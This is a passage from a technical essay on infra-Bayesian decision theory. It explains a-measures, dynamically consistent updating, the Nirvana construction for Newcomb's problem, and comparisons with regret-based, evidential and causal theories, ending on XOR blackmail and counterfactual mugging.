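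A reader of the 2020 posts found a variation in which separate updating contradicts the best advance plan instead of producing a tie. In this variation, REVERSE HEADS gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" after heads. Before the flip, matching the coin is worth 0.3 in the worst case, and always saying "tails" is still worth 0.5. After heads, separate updating favours "heads", which has a worst case of 0.1, over "tails", which has a worst case of 0. An agent that updates this way abandons its plan of always saying "tails" and lowers its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.3.

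The same problem arises in statistics and economics. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of an agency that publishes a rule for approving new drugs, then wants to reject a drug whose trial data meet every condition in the rule. They note that neither maximin nor minimax regret is dynamically consistent in general when a decision maker updates each prior in a set separately.

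### Keeping the value of the other branch

Updating each distribution separately discards the probability it gave the observation. This does no harm in the coin problem, because both distributions gave heads a probability of 1/2. But suppose distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. Bayes' rule rescales both to a total of 1, so Murphy can then choose B as freely as A, even though the observation was fifty times as likely under A.

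The agent could skip the rescaling, so that A keeps a total weight of 0.5 and B a total weight of 0.01. A distribution whose weights need not add up to 1 is called a *measure*. This change alone makes things worse. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no action can now be worth more than 0.01 under B. B will almost always be the worst case and so determine the decision, even though it gave the observation a probability of only 0.01.

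B looks so bad only because nearly all of its expected reward was in the branch that did not happen. The agent can correct for this by adding that reward back. If the other branch was worth 0.5 under both distributions, it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 under B. If the agent's next choice earns x under A and y under B, the totals are 0.25 + 0.5x and 0.495 + 0.01y. A is now the worst case whenever x is less than 0.49 + 0.02y, so B is the worst case only if the agent is already doing fairly well under A.

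In the coin problem, the agent keeps a weight of 0.5 on heads under each rule. It adds what its plan to say "tails" would have earned after tails, which is 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

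These are the values the two plans had before the flip, so the agent still prefers "tails".

After each observation, a Bayesian rescales so that probabilities add up to 1, whereas Kosoy and Appel rescale so that the worst possible future is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If every reward after heads were 0, the agent's guarantee would be the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.25. If every reward after heads were 1, the guarantee would be the smaller of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.75. The agent therefore subtracts 0.25 from both added values, then divides the results and the weights by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. COPY and REVERSE HEADS both end up with weight 1, with added values of 0.5 and 0 respectively. Saying "heads" is now worth min(1 + 0.5, 0 + 0) = 0, and saying "tails" is worth min(0 + 0.5, 1 + 0) = 0.5.

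The added values depend on what the agent would have said after tails. If it had planned to say "heads" there, the tails branch would have contributed 0 under COPY and still 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would then be worth min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25, and saying "tails" would be worth min(0, 0.75) = 0. After rescaling, these values become 0.5 and 0. The best answer after heads is now "heads". This agrees with the first table, where an agent committed to "heads" after tails does better by also saying "heads" after heads.

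### A-measures and infradistributions

Each rule in this calculation has become a pair: a measure on what can still happen, and a number for what the agent would have earned elsewhere. Such pairs are the *a-measures* mentioned earlier, short for affine measures. Let X be the set of possible histories, and let f be a function that gives each history a total reward between 0 and 1. An a-measure (m, b) consists of a measure m on X and a number b ≥ 0. It values f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum, or the integral, of f weighted by m. A set B of a-measures values f at

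E_B(f) = min over (m, b) ∈ B of [m(f) + b].

A credal set is the special case in which every m adds up to 1 and every b is 0.

Two different sets can give the same value to every f. If (m, b) is in a set, adding (m, b + 0.1) changes no values, because Murphy will never choose it. He also gains nothing by choosing an a-measure made from (m, b) by taking a weight of 0.1 away from some history and adding 0.1 to b, because f is at most 1 and so the total cannot fall. Kosoy and Appel add every such a-measure to get the set's *upper completion*. The change made to (m, b) in the second case has a negative weight on one history, so their proofs use signed a-measures, in which b must be at least as large as the total negative weight. Signed a-measures are a technical device and do not appear in the final results.

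The *minimal points* of a set are the members that additions of this kind cannot produce from another member. Two closed, convex sets agree on every f exactly when they have the same minimal points. This also makes computation possible. Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the minimal points that are not averages of others, as one can store a polygon by listing its corners. Apart from the rescaling, the update sends straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates a new corner.

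An *infradistribution* is a nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set whose minimal points have no negative weights. It must satisfy a continuity condition and assign the values 0 and 1 to the constant functions 0 and 1, respectively.

To write down the update in general, let L be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others. Let g be the agent's reward function, which matters here only on the histories that the observation has ruled out. Each a-measure then changes as follows:

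(m, b) → (1/P) · (mL, b + m((1 − L)g) − c),

where c = E_B((1 − L)g) and P = E_B(L + (1 − L)g) − c.

Here mL is m restricted to the histories that fit the observation, c is the guarantee if all rewards from now on are 0, and P is the gap between that and the guarantee if all of them are 1. In the coin problem, c is 0.25 and P is 0.5. If B contains only one probability distribution μ, then P is the ordinary probability of the observation, the new b is 0, and the formula is Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can forget the other branch because its value is the same for every option and cancels out. It doesn't cancel when Murphy chooses among several distributions, since the value may differ from one distribution to the next.

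P plays the role of a probability, but it also depends on how much the agent has at stake. If the other branch is worth v under both A and B, the formula gives P = (1 − v) × 0.01 + v × 0.5. P therefore equals B's probability for the observation, 0.01, when the other branch is worth nothing (v = 0), and rises to A's probability, 0.5, when that branch is certain to give the maximum (v = 1).

When the agent has a prior over several infradistributions, it updates each one separately and multiplies that infradistribution's prior weight by its P. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the coin hypothesis above and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads and COPY applies. After heads, the values of P are 0.5 and 1, so the normalized weights are 1/3 and 2/3. A hypothesis drops out if its P is 0, which means that nothing the agent does from now on can improve its guarantee under that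 hypothesis. If P is 0 for every hypothesis, the update is undefined, just as a Bayesian can't condition on an event of probability 0.

### Sets of a-measures as concave functionals

After the update on heads, let x be the agent's reward if COPY applies and y its reward if REVERSE HEADS applies. The whole updated set then amounts to one formula:

h(x, y) = min(x + 0.5, y).

The point (1, 0) represents saying "heads" and has value 0, while (0, 1) represents saying "tails" and has value 0.5. The formula is *monotone*, meaning that its value never falls when x or y rises. It is also *concave*, meaning that the value of an average of two points is at least the average of their values. For example, h(0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two answers, is 0.5, while the average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25.

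Kosoy and Appel proved that this works in general. Every infradistribution defines a function h that takes a reward function f and returns its value E_B(f). A function like h, whose input is itself a function, is called a *functional*. This one is concave, monotone and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Conversely, every functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, the set of all pairs (m, b) for which m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. This correspondence is a form of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis. A probability distribution corresponds to a functional that is also linear, so infradistributions generalize probability distributions by relaxing linearity to concavity. This is why much of probability theory has a counterpart here, and why Kosoy and Appel can prove many results about sets in a few lines by working with functionals.

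The functional also shows behaviour that credal sets don't allow. Suppose that after heads the agent no longer has to answer. It has 0.5 and may stake any part of it, at even odds, on REVERSE HEADS being the true rule. A stake of s leaves it with 0.5 − s under COPY and 0.5 + s under REVERSE HEADS. The functional gives this bet a value of min(1 − s, 0.5 + s), which is highest at s = 0.25. With a credal set containing the two rules, the agent would value the same bet at 0.5 − s and stake nothing. Kosoy pointed out that an agent with a credal set and a single bet always has an optimal stake of all or nothing, whereas with a-measures the best stake can lie in between.

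This freedom troubled one reader, who asked what fact about the world could make a set of a-measures the right one. A credal set is a claim about the world, since the true distribution is either in it or not. Kosoy answered that an agent using a credal set is guaranteed a certain expected reward if the true distribution is in the set, and guaranteed nothing otherwise. With a set of a-measures, the size of the guarantee varies with the true distribution, so the set can be thought of as a fuzzy set, to which distributions belong by degrees. That is a reasonable reading of h, for which the guarantee is larger under COPY than under REVERSE HEADS. But the extra 0.5 under COPY comes from the agent's own prospects before the flip, and isn't evidence about the coin or the rules.

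### Dynamic consistency and its price

Suppose the agent has fixed what it would do if the observation did not occur. For every way of continuing after the observation, the definitions give

value in advance = c + P × value after the update.

In the coin problem, this is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for saying "heads". As long as P is positive, a continuation that looks better after the observation also looked better before it, and continuations that tie after it also tied before it. This is the dynamic consistency theorem, Theorem 5 in Kosoy and Appel's August 2020 post on belief functions, and it holds for causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses. A companion result is that updating on successive observations one at a time is equivalent to updating on all of them together.

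The drawback is that the agent can't update without knowing its reward function and its plan for the situations that did not arise. Suppose that REVERSE HEADS gave a reward of 1 after tails instead of 0.5. The added value under REVERSE HEADS would then be 0.5, the same as under COPY, and the two answers after heads would tie at 0.5. So a reward that the agent can no longer receive affects what it should say now. People with different goals can all use the same Bayesian posterior, but an infra-Bayesian update is valid only for the goal and plan used to compute it.

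Knowing one's plan for every unrealised situation is also demanding, and Appel described it as part of a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not meet. Kosoy expects practical algorithms to use simpler updates. She suspects, for example, that where an agent can always get back from one state to another, it would lose little by remembering only its current state.

The reader who proposed the variation with 0.1 also asked why the earlier self should be right and the later self wrong. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, since nothing forces a person's beliefs today to follow from yesterday's. She argued for consistency from learning theory, where researchers judge an algorithm by its regret as evaluated from the prior, so an algorithm designed to do well by that standard should keep to it. She allowed that the earlier self sometimes has reason to trust the later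 one more, such as when the agent has since run computations whose results it could not foresee.

Lim and Park instead restore consistency by changing the judgement made in advance. Their decision maker assigns probabilities to the possible observations, works out a worst case separately after each one, and averages the results. In the coin example, either answer after heads has a worst case of 0, and "tails" after tails has a worst case of 0.5. Always saying "tails" and matching the coin are then both worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The decision maker is indifferent between them both before and after the flip, so there is no conflict. The method is also easier to use, because one can plan backwards from the last decision without looking at other branches. But it lets Murphy use COPY after heads for one of the answers and REVERSE HEADS after tails, within the same plan. If a single rule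 applies throughout, the agent could have had a guarantee of 0.5, but this method can't show this.

Lim and Park also show that when a maximin plan is the best response to a single worst prior, updating that prior by Bayes' rule supports the plan after almost every observation. But that prior, like an a-measure, depends on the decision problem and the options available.

### Weighted distributions and regret

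Attaching weights to the distributions in a set predates infra-Bayesianism. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a bakery's robot that falls down a flight of stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten are. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and count the broken ones before deciding, which costs 4,999.

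| Action | Payoff if 1 is broken | Payoff if 10 are broken | Regret if 1 is broken | Regret if 10 are broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Count | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Under maximin, the robot goes back because every other action could end in a loss. Under *minimax regret*, it counts because counting has the smallest maximum regret.

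Then a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are unbroken. This had a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. If the robot updates the two distributions separately, it learns nothing about which is true, and even a report that the first 990 were unbroken wouldn't change that. Halpern and Leung instead multiply each distribution's weight by the probability it gave the report, and rescale so that the largest weight is 1. Starting from equal weights, the robot ends up with weights of 1 for one broken cupcake and about 0.39 for ten. When the regrets are multiplied by these weights, the largest regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900 while that of counting stays at 4,999, so the robot now carries on.

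These weighted distributions look like a-measures with b = 0, but they behave sensibly without an added value because regret is a quantity to minimize. A small weight shrinks the regrets under a distribution, which makes them less likely to be the largest. The same weight applied to rewards makes them more likely to be the lowest, which is the problem that b had to correct.

Minimizing regret uses the evidence better in this example. An infra-Bayesian robot with both distributions in one set would go back with or without the report, because only going back is safe if ten cupcakes are broken. To learn from the report, it would need to treat the two heights as separate hypotheses with prior weights, which would make it an ordinary Bayesian. However, Halpern and Leung's weights are appropriate only if one fixed distribution produces all the observations, as with repeated flips of a coin whose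 bias never changes.

Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose that, before the report, the robot has a fourth action with twice the gains and losses of carrying on. The largest regret of counting rises to 14,999, while the largest regret of carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot therefore switches from counting to carrying on because of an action it doesn't take. Under maximin, adding an option never changes the ranking of the others.

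When an agent makes decisions in sequence, we must also specify whether the menu includes options it once had and has since lost. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) characterises when a form of dynamic consistency holds for menus that include these forgone opportunities. An agent that minimises regret this way must keep track of options it can no longer take.

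Kosoy has observed that minimax regret is a special case of maximin if hypotheses may depend on the reward function. In the coin problem, the best attainable expected reward is 1 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. If b is 1 minus the best attainable reward, it is 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. A policy's expected reward plus b is then 1 minus its regret under each rule, so maximin over these a-measures picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Always saying "tails" and matching the coin both have a largest regret of 0.5, so this agent would be indifferent between them.

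Kosoy prefers ordinary maximin because minimax regret works badly with learning. The closest thing to a learning theory for minimax regret concerns slot machines whose payoffs an opponent sets in every round, and it compares the learner's winnings to those of the best single arm. This comparison assumes that the opponent ignores what the learner does. If the opponent reacts, the recorded payoffs don't show what a player who kept to one arm would have won, because that player would have faced different payoffs. The assumption is least safe for an agent that other parts of its world can predict. Kosoy adds that in problems where actions also change the agent's later situation, keeping this kind of regret low would take an infeasible amount of data.

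Kosoy has since asked which decision rules permit learning. Maximin and a fixed blend of the worst case and the best case both do for some natural classes of hypotheses. Rules that never value a larger set of possibilities below a smaller one apparently do too, though they in effect assume that the world is favorable to the agent. The sum of two worst cases, each for a different reward function, does not permit learning in general. She left open whether any other continuous rules do. If none do, learnability would be a new argument for maximin.

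## Newcomb's problem: turning dependence on a policy into a choice among environments

In the bribe problem, Murphy treated an honest agent as a corrupt one because nothing in the hypothesis penalized him for that mistake. Kosoy and Appel found a way to add a penalty, and Newcomb's problem is the simplest example of how it works.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In Nozick's version, a being, here called Omega, has never predicted the agent's choices wrongly, as far as the agent knows, and has often been right about other people. Omega offers the agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Omega has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it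 empty otherwise. Knowing all this, the agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action by what it brings about. Neither choice can change what is in the opaque box, so the agent uses the same probability q that the box is full for both. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

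Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent judges each action by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. If Omega predicts correctly with probability α, whether the agent takes one box or both, then taking one box has an expected payoff of 1,000,000α and taking both has an expected payoff of 1,000,000(1 − α) + 1,000. Taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly above chance.

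The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as one between efficacious and auspicious acts. In its example, twins who cannot communicate play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each twin's cooperation is a good sign that the other will cooperate too, but doesn't cause it. Similarly, taking one box is a good sign that the million is there, but doesn't put it there.

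People who take one box tend to leave with far more money, and they cite this in defense of their choice. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this doesn't vindicate evidential theory, because its success in Newcomb problems does not carry over to other problems. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, dispute the usual argument for taking both boxes. They give counterexamples to the principle that one should always take an option that does better regardless of how things outside one's control have turned out, but they still defend taking both boxes, for a different reason.

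A causal agent might even take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study the idea that the agent should assign some probability to being a simulation run by the predictor. If it is one, taking one box *causes* Omega to fill the real box. If the agent assigns this probability s and cares about what its real counterpart receives, taking one box gains 1,000,000s and gives up 1,000(1 − s), so a value of s just under one in a thousand is enough. Unlike Kosoy and Appel's argument, this one depends on how Omega makes its predictions.

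### Two environments are not enough

An infra-Bayesian agent needs a set of environments, and the obvious set has two members: "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Under maximin, taking one box is worth min(1,000,000, 0) = 0 and taking both is worth min(1,001,000, 1,000) = 1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes and, if Omega's prediction is accurate, gets $1,000.

This hypothesis leaves out Omega's accuracy. An environment has to give an outcome for every action, so "the box is empty" includes the outcome where an agent takes one box and finds nothing. That outcome never occurs if Omega is accurate, but it still determines the value of taking one box.

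Newcomb's problem can also be modelled with a single ordinary environment. The agent sees what was in the opaque box only after it has chosen, so it can treat the money as a response to its action. The environment pays $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and a Bayesian who believes in it takes one box. This shortcut works because Omega predicts the same action that leads to the payment. It fails in the bribe problem, where the payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

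### The Nirvana construction

Kosoy and Appel's method covers both cases. It starts from a policy-dependent environment ν.

Each policy σ is given an ordinary environment e_σ, made by writing σ into ν in place of the agent's real policy. In e_σ, Omega therefore acts as if the agent followed σ, whatever policy the agent really follows. A further rule says that if the agent takes an action other than the one σ gives for the current history, it goes to *Nirvana*, an imaginary outcome of infinite reward, and the history ends. Because σ is a fixed part of e_σ, checking this rule takes only the history and the latest action, so e_σ meets the definition of an environment.

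The hypothesis is the set of all these environments, with no probabilities attached. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = min over σ of E(U | π, e_σ).

In Newcomb's problem there are only two policies, so there are two environments.

| Agent's policy | Written-in policy: one box | Written-in policy: both boxes | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

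Taking one box now has a guarantee of $1,000,000, against $1,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one.

Murphy picks the environment that minimizes the agent's reward. The reward stays finite only if the environment's hard-coded policy matches the agent's own, so he picks the matching environment. This has the same effect as Omega predicting the agent's policy correctly. Diffractor and Vanessa describe this as an "acausal channel" from the policy to the environment, which exists because Murphy sees the policy before he picks.

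Murphy must choose the environment after the agent chooses its policy. If Murphy chose first, the agent could defy the policy written into the environment and reach Nirvana every time. A Bayesian who gave both environments some probability could not rank the two policies, because each would have infinite expected reward. For an optimistic agent, which judges each policy by its best case, Diffractor and Vanessa note that a misprediction by Omega should lead to hell instead of Nirvana. Hell would not work for a pessimistic agent, because Murphy would mispredict every policy and make them all equally bad.

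No policy guarantees infinite reward, because each policy has an environment that never sends it to Nirvana. The agent therefore doesn't sacrifice everything else to pursue infinite reward. Kosoy and Appel require every belief function to meet this condition. Experience will not refute the agent's belief in Nirvana. As Kosoy explained to Filan (2021), an accurate predictor never makes a false prediction for the agent to see, so the agent can believe anything about what would follow one.

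Suppose Omega reads the agent's policy correctly but puts the wrong amount in the box 10% of the time. The agent still goes to Nirvana only if it departs from the written-in policy, and a wrongly filled box doesn't count as a departure. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

The same method solves the bribe problem, in which a fair coin decides whether the agent gets an offer. On heads it gets the offer, and accepting gives a reward of 0.2. On tails it receives 1 if it would have refused. If the agent's policy is to refuse and Murphy writes in "accept", the agent has a 50% chance of getting the offer, refusing it and reaching Nirvana. Murphy must therefore write in "refuse", and the policy is worth its true expected reward of 0.5. By the same reasoning, accepting is worth 0.1. The agent therefore refuses, whereas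 it accepted with ordinary environments alone.

Whenever a wrong written-in policy has some chance of being exposed, V(π) equals the expected reward of π in the original policy-dependent environment. The agent then follows the policy that is best judged before any observation, as *updateless decision theory* (UDT) recommends. In some problems, a wrong written-in policy has no chance of being exposed, and the pseudocausality condition separates these problems from the rest.

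### Infinite reward or reward 1 forever

Diffractor and Vanessa describe two versions of Nirvana. The first gives infinite reward, as above. The second gives a reward of 1, the ordinary maximum, at every later step.

Both versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. If $1,001,000 counts as a reward of 1, then $1,000,000 is about 0.999 and $1,000 about 0.001. Taking one box is worth min(0.999, 1) = 0.999, and taking both is worth min(1, 0.001) = 0.001. The agent's only action tests the prediction immediately and with certainty, so a Nirvana worth 1 is enough to deter Murphy from choosing an environment where the prediction is wrong.

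A finite Nirvana reward may not be enough if the test is unlikely. Suppose that the agent is offered a bribe only 1% of the time. When there is no offer, it can either wait for a payment of 1 or 0 that depends on its honesty, or take a sure 0.5. Refusing bribes and waiting is worth 0.99. But if Nirvana is worth 1, Murphy can hard-code a policy that accepts bribes and waits. The honest agent then reaches Nirvana 1% of the time and otherwise receives nothing, for an expected value of 0.01. Taking the sure payment is worth almost 0.5 whatever Murphy does, so the agent chooses that and gives up nearly half of what it could have had. It would wait only if Nirvana were worth about 50 or more, and Murphy would still gain by mispredicting it until Nirvana was worth 99. An infinite reward works however unlikely the offer is, because any positive chance of receiving it has infinite expected value.

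Distance in time has the same effect, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step from step 500 onwards adds only 0.99^500, or about 0.007, to the total. If Omega pays the agent today according to what it will do at step 500, Murphy can mispredict that action whenever the agent loses more than 0.007 as a result. A more patient agent, with a γ of 0.9999, would value the same Nirvana at about 0.95.

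The infinite version can therefore express more problems, but it complicates the mathematics. The signed measures that Kosoy and Appel use in their proofs can't have negative weight on Nirvana, since that would give a value of minus infinity. When the agent updates, it must first discard every a-measure that gives Nirvana a positive weight in the branch that did not happen, or the guaranteed value b would become infinite. Averaging several causal hypotheses into a prior can break one of the conditions on belief functions, so they remove Nirvana, take the average and put Nirvana back. They expected most of these difficulties to disappear if Nirvana instead gave a reward of 1 forever, which also fits learning theory more closely.

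### Why the policies are deterministic

Giving Nirvana infinite reward fails if the agent can randomise in private. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, and takes one box on heads and both on tails. Whichever of the two policies Murphy hard-codes into the environment, the agent departs from it half the time, so its expected reward is infinite. It would therefore prefer tossing the coin to anything else, because of a reward it never actually receives.

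Writing random policies into the environments doesn't help, because if a written-in policy gives both actions some probability, neither action contradicts it. Against an agent that always takes one box, Murphy could write in a policy that takes one box with probability one in a million. Omega then fills the box with the same probability, so it holds $1 on average, and the agent can do nothing to prove the prediction wrong. Murphy can make the probability as small as he likes, so the guarantee for taking one box falls towards 0. Taking both boxes still guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both, as it did with the two plain environments.

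This is one reason Diffractor and Vanessa leave all randomness to the environment. To use a random device, the agent takes the action of entering a string of bits into a random number generator, then sees the bits that come back and acts on them. "Press the button, then take one box on heads and both on tails" is a deterministic policy, because it gives one definite action after every history. Murphy can write this policy into the environment like any other, and any departure from it can be detected.

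The problem description must then also cover the device and what Omega knows about it. If Omega can foresee the coin, an agent that uses it receives $1,000,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, an average of $500,500. If Omega leaves the box empty for anyone who would use the coin, the average is $500. Always taking one box is better in both cases.

This approach also covers agents whose random devices are poor or missing. Diffractor and Vanessa mention a nanobot too small to hold anything better than a fast, insecure random number generator, and a chip that produces too many zeros in a strong magnetic field. The approach can also represent an opponent who reads the agent's mind and knows the probabilities it has chosen, but can't predict the random outcome.

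### A program that plays Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also ran their program on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their agent may randomise, so its policy is a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this probability equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The agent's expected reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p for the dollar it collects when it takes both boxes. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the expected reward by 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55.

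The program switched at that point, taking both boxes below an accuracy of 0.55 and one box above it. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. An evidential agent would switch at the same accuracy. The threshold is higher than the original problem's 0.5005 because the guaranteed dollar is a tenth of the prize instead of a thousandth.

The result confirms that the program computes what it should, but it is little evidence about whether an agent could discover the right policy. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they write that there was nothing to learn. The run doesn't test the Nirvana construction either, because the program's beliefs depend directly on the policy. The program looks up the expected reward for each p and picks the highest. This direct dependence also lets it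 allow random policies. Any program with the same formula would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policy in two other games with predictors, some versions of which require the agent to randomise.

### Is this evidential reasoning in disguise?

A reader of a later introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the Nirvana construction only disguises a familiar idea. An evidential agent that assigns zero probability to a wrong prediction compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, so it takes one. Murphy never picks the infinite entries, which rules out the same two outcomes. The introduction's author agreed that infra-Bayesianism and evidential decision theory coincide in Newcomb's problem but said that they differ elsewhere.

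In the bribe problem, for example, suppose the coin has landed heads and the agent has its offer. An evidential agent now ignores the tails branch and compares 0.2 for accepting with 0 for refusing. It accepts, and agents like it average 0.1. A causal agent does the same. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the tails branch, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the environment for an honest agent and 0 in the one for a corrupt agent. Refusing is still worth 0.5 and accepting 0.1, so the agent refuses as planned. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* finds similar disagreements in XOR blackmail, where evidential theory goes wrong, and in counterfactual mugging, where both older theories do.

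The theories also require different inputs. An evidential agent needs the probability of a full box given each of its actions, which is undefined for an action it is certain not to take. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each policy by the worst Murphy could do against it, without assigning probabilities to its own actions.

A Bayesian could also refuse the bribe by choosing a whole policy in advance and keeping to it, as UDT recommends. But Kosoy told Filan that nobody had given UDT a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. She also starts by asking what model an agent would arrive at from its own experience, whereas philosophers usually start by giving the agent a causal diagram.

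Another critic thought that Nirvana built in the answer. He asked why wrong predictions should get infinite value, rather than be excluded, if the aim is to ignore them. Kosoy and Appel had already proved that one can exclude them. Without Nirvana, the belief function for Newcomb's problem has one outcome for each policy, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and it leads to the same choice. In later work, Kosoy treats a wrong prediction as a contradiction, which needs no infinite reward. Appel has since written that Nirvana went from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics.

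That answers the complaint about infinity, but somebody still has to tell the agent that Omega predicts correctly. Kosoy replied that a decision theory should be judged by how well a learning agent does when it faces such problems repeatedly. Newcomb's original problem is a weak test by that standard because, as she acknowledged, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent also learns to take one box. Such an agent fails in other games with predictors, where the outcome depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation.

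## XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging: pseudocausal hypotheses

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing before it chooses, so its policy is a single action. In other problems with predictors, the agent receives some information first, and its payoff can depend on how it would have reacted to information it never received. Kosoy and Appel's pseudocausal hypotheses cover many of these problems, two of which Gelb worked through in 2025.

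### A letter about termites

An agent's house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict perfectly what the agent will do. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two statements is true: the house has termites, or the agent would pay. The letter explains this rule, and the agent knows that the blackmailer follows it. The problem is called *XOR blackmail* after the logical operation "exclusive or".

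| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter, pays $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Gelb measures outcomes by *losses*, which here range from 0 for no cost to 1 for a cost of $1 million. Paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.01. The termites do the same damage under either policy, so the difference is due to the $1,000 that a payer hands over in 99% of cases.

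An evidential agent pays. Given the letter, paying would mean that the house has no termites and refusing would mean that it does, so the agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1 million. A causal agent refuses because paying can't remove any termites and only adds $1,000 to its losses.

The evidential agent would pay any demand below $1 million. If the blackmailer asked for $900,000, a policy of paying would cost 0.99 × $900,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $901,000 on average, while a policy of refusing would still cost $10,000.

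Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have lost $1,000 and those who refuse have lost $1 million, as a defender of evidential theory can point out. But payers receive the letter 99 times as often as refusers do, and the comparison leaves out everyone who doesn't receive it. That group includes 99% of refusers, and the 1% of payers whose houses have termites.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses XOR blackmail as a counterexample to evidential theory. Paying costs far more in an earlier version from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). An AI system that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the system demands $100 million under the same kind of rule. Paying costs about $100.2 million on average, while refusing costs $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein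 add that a well-known defence of evidential theory, which relies on the agent knowing itself well enough, doesn't help here.

David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", favouring actions that would be good news over actions that do good. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right, but that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't show it because some rival theories also take one box. XOR blackmail is better evidence for the complaint, since the evidential agent pays only to avoid being someone with termites.

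### A coin that has already landed

In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 in expectation, and refusing is worth $0. On Gelb's scale for this problem, winning $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1. Paying therefore has an expected loss of 0.5, while refusing leaves the agent's money unchanged, which is a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

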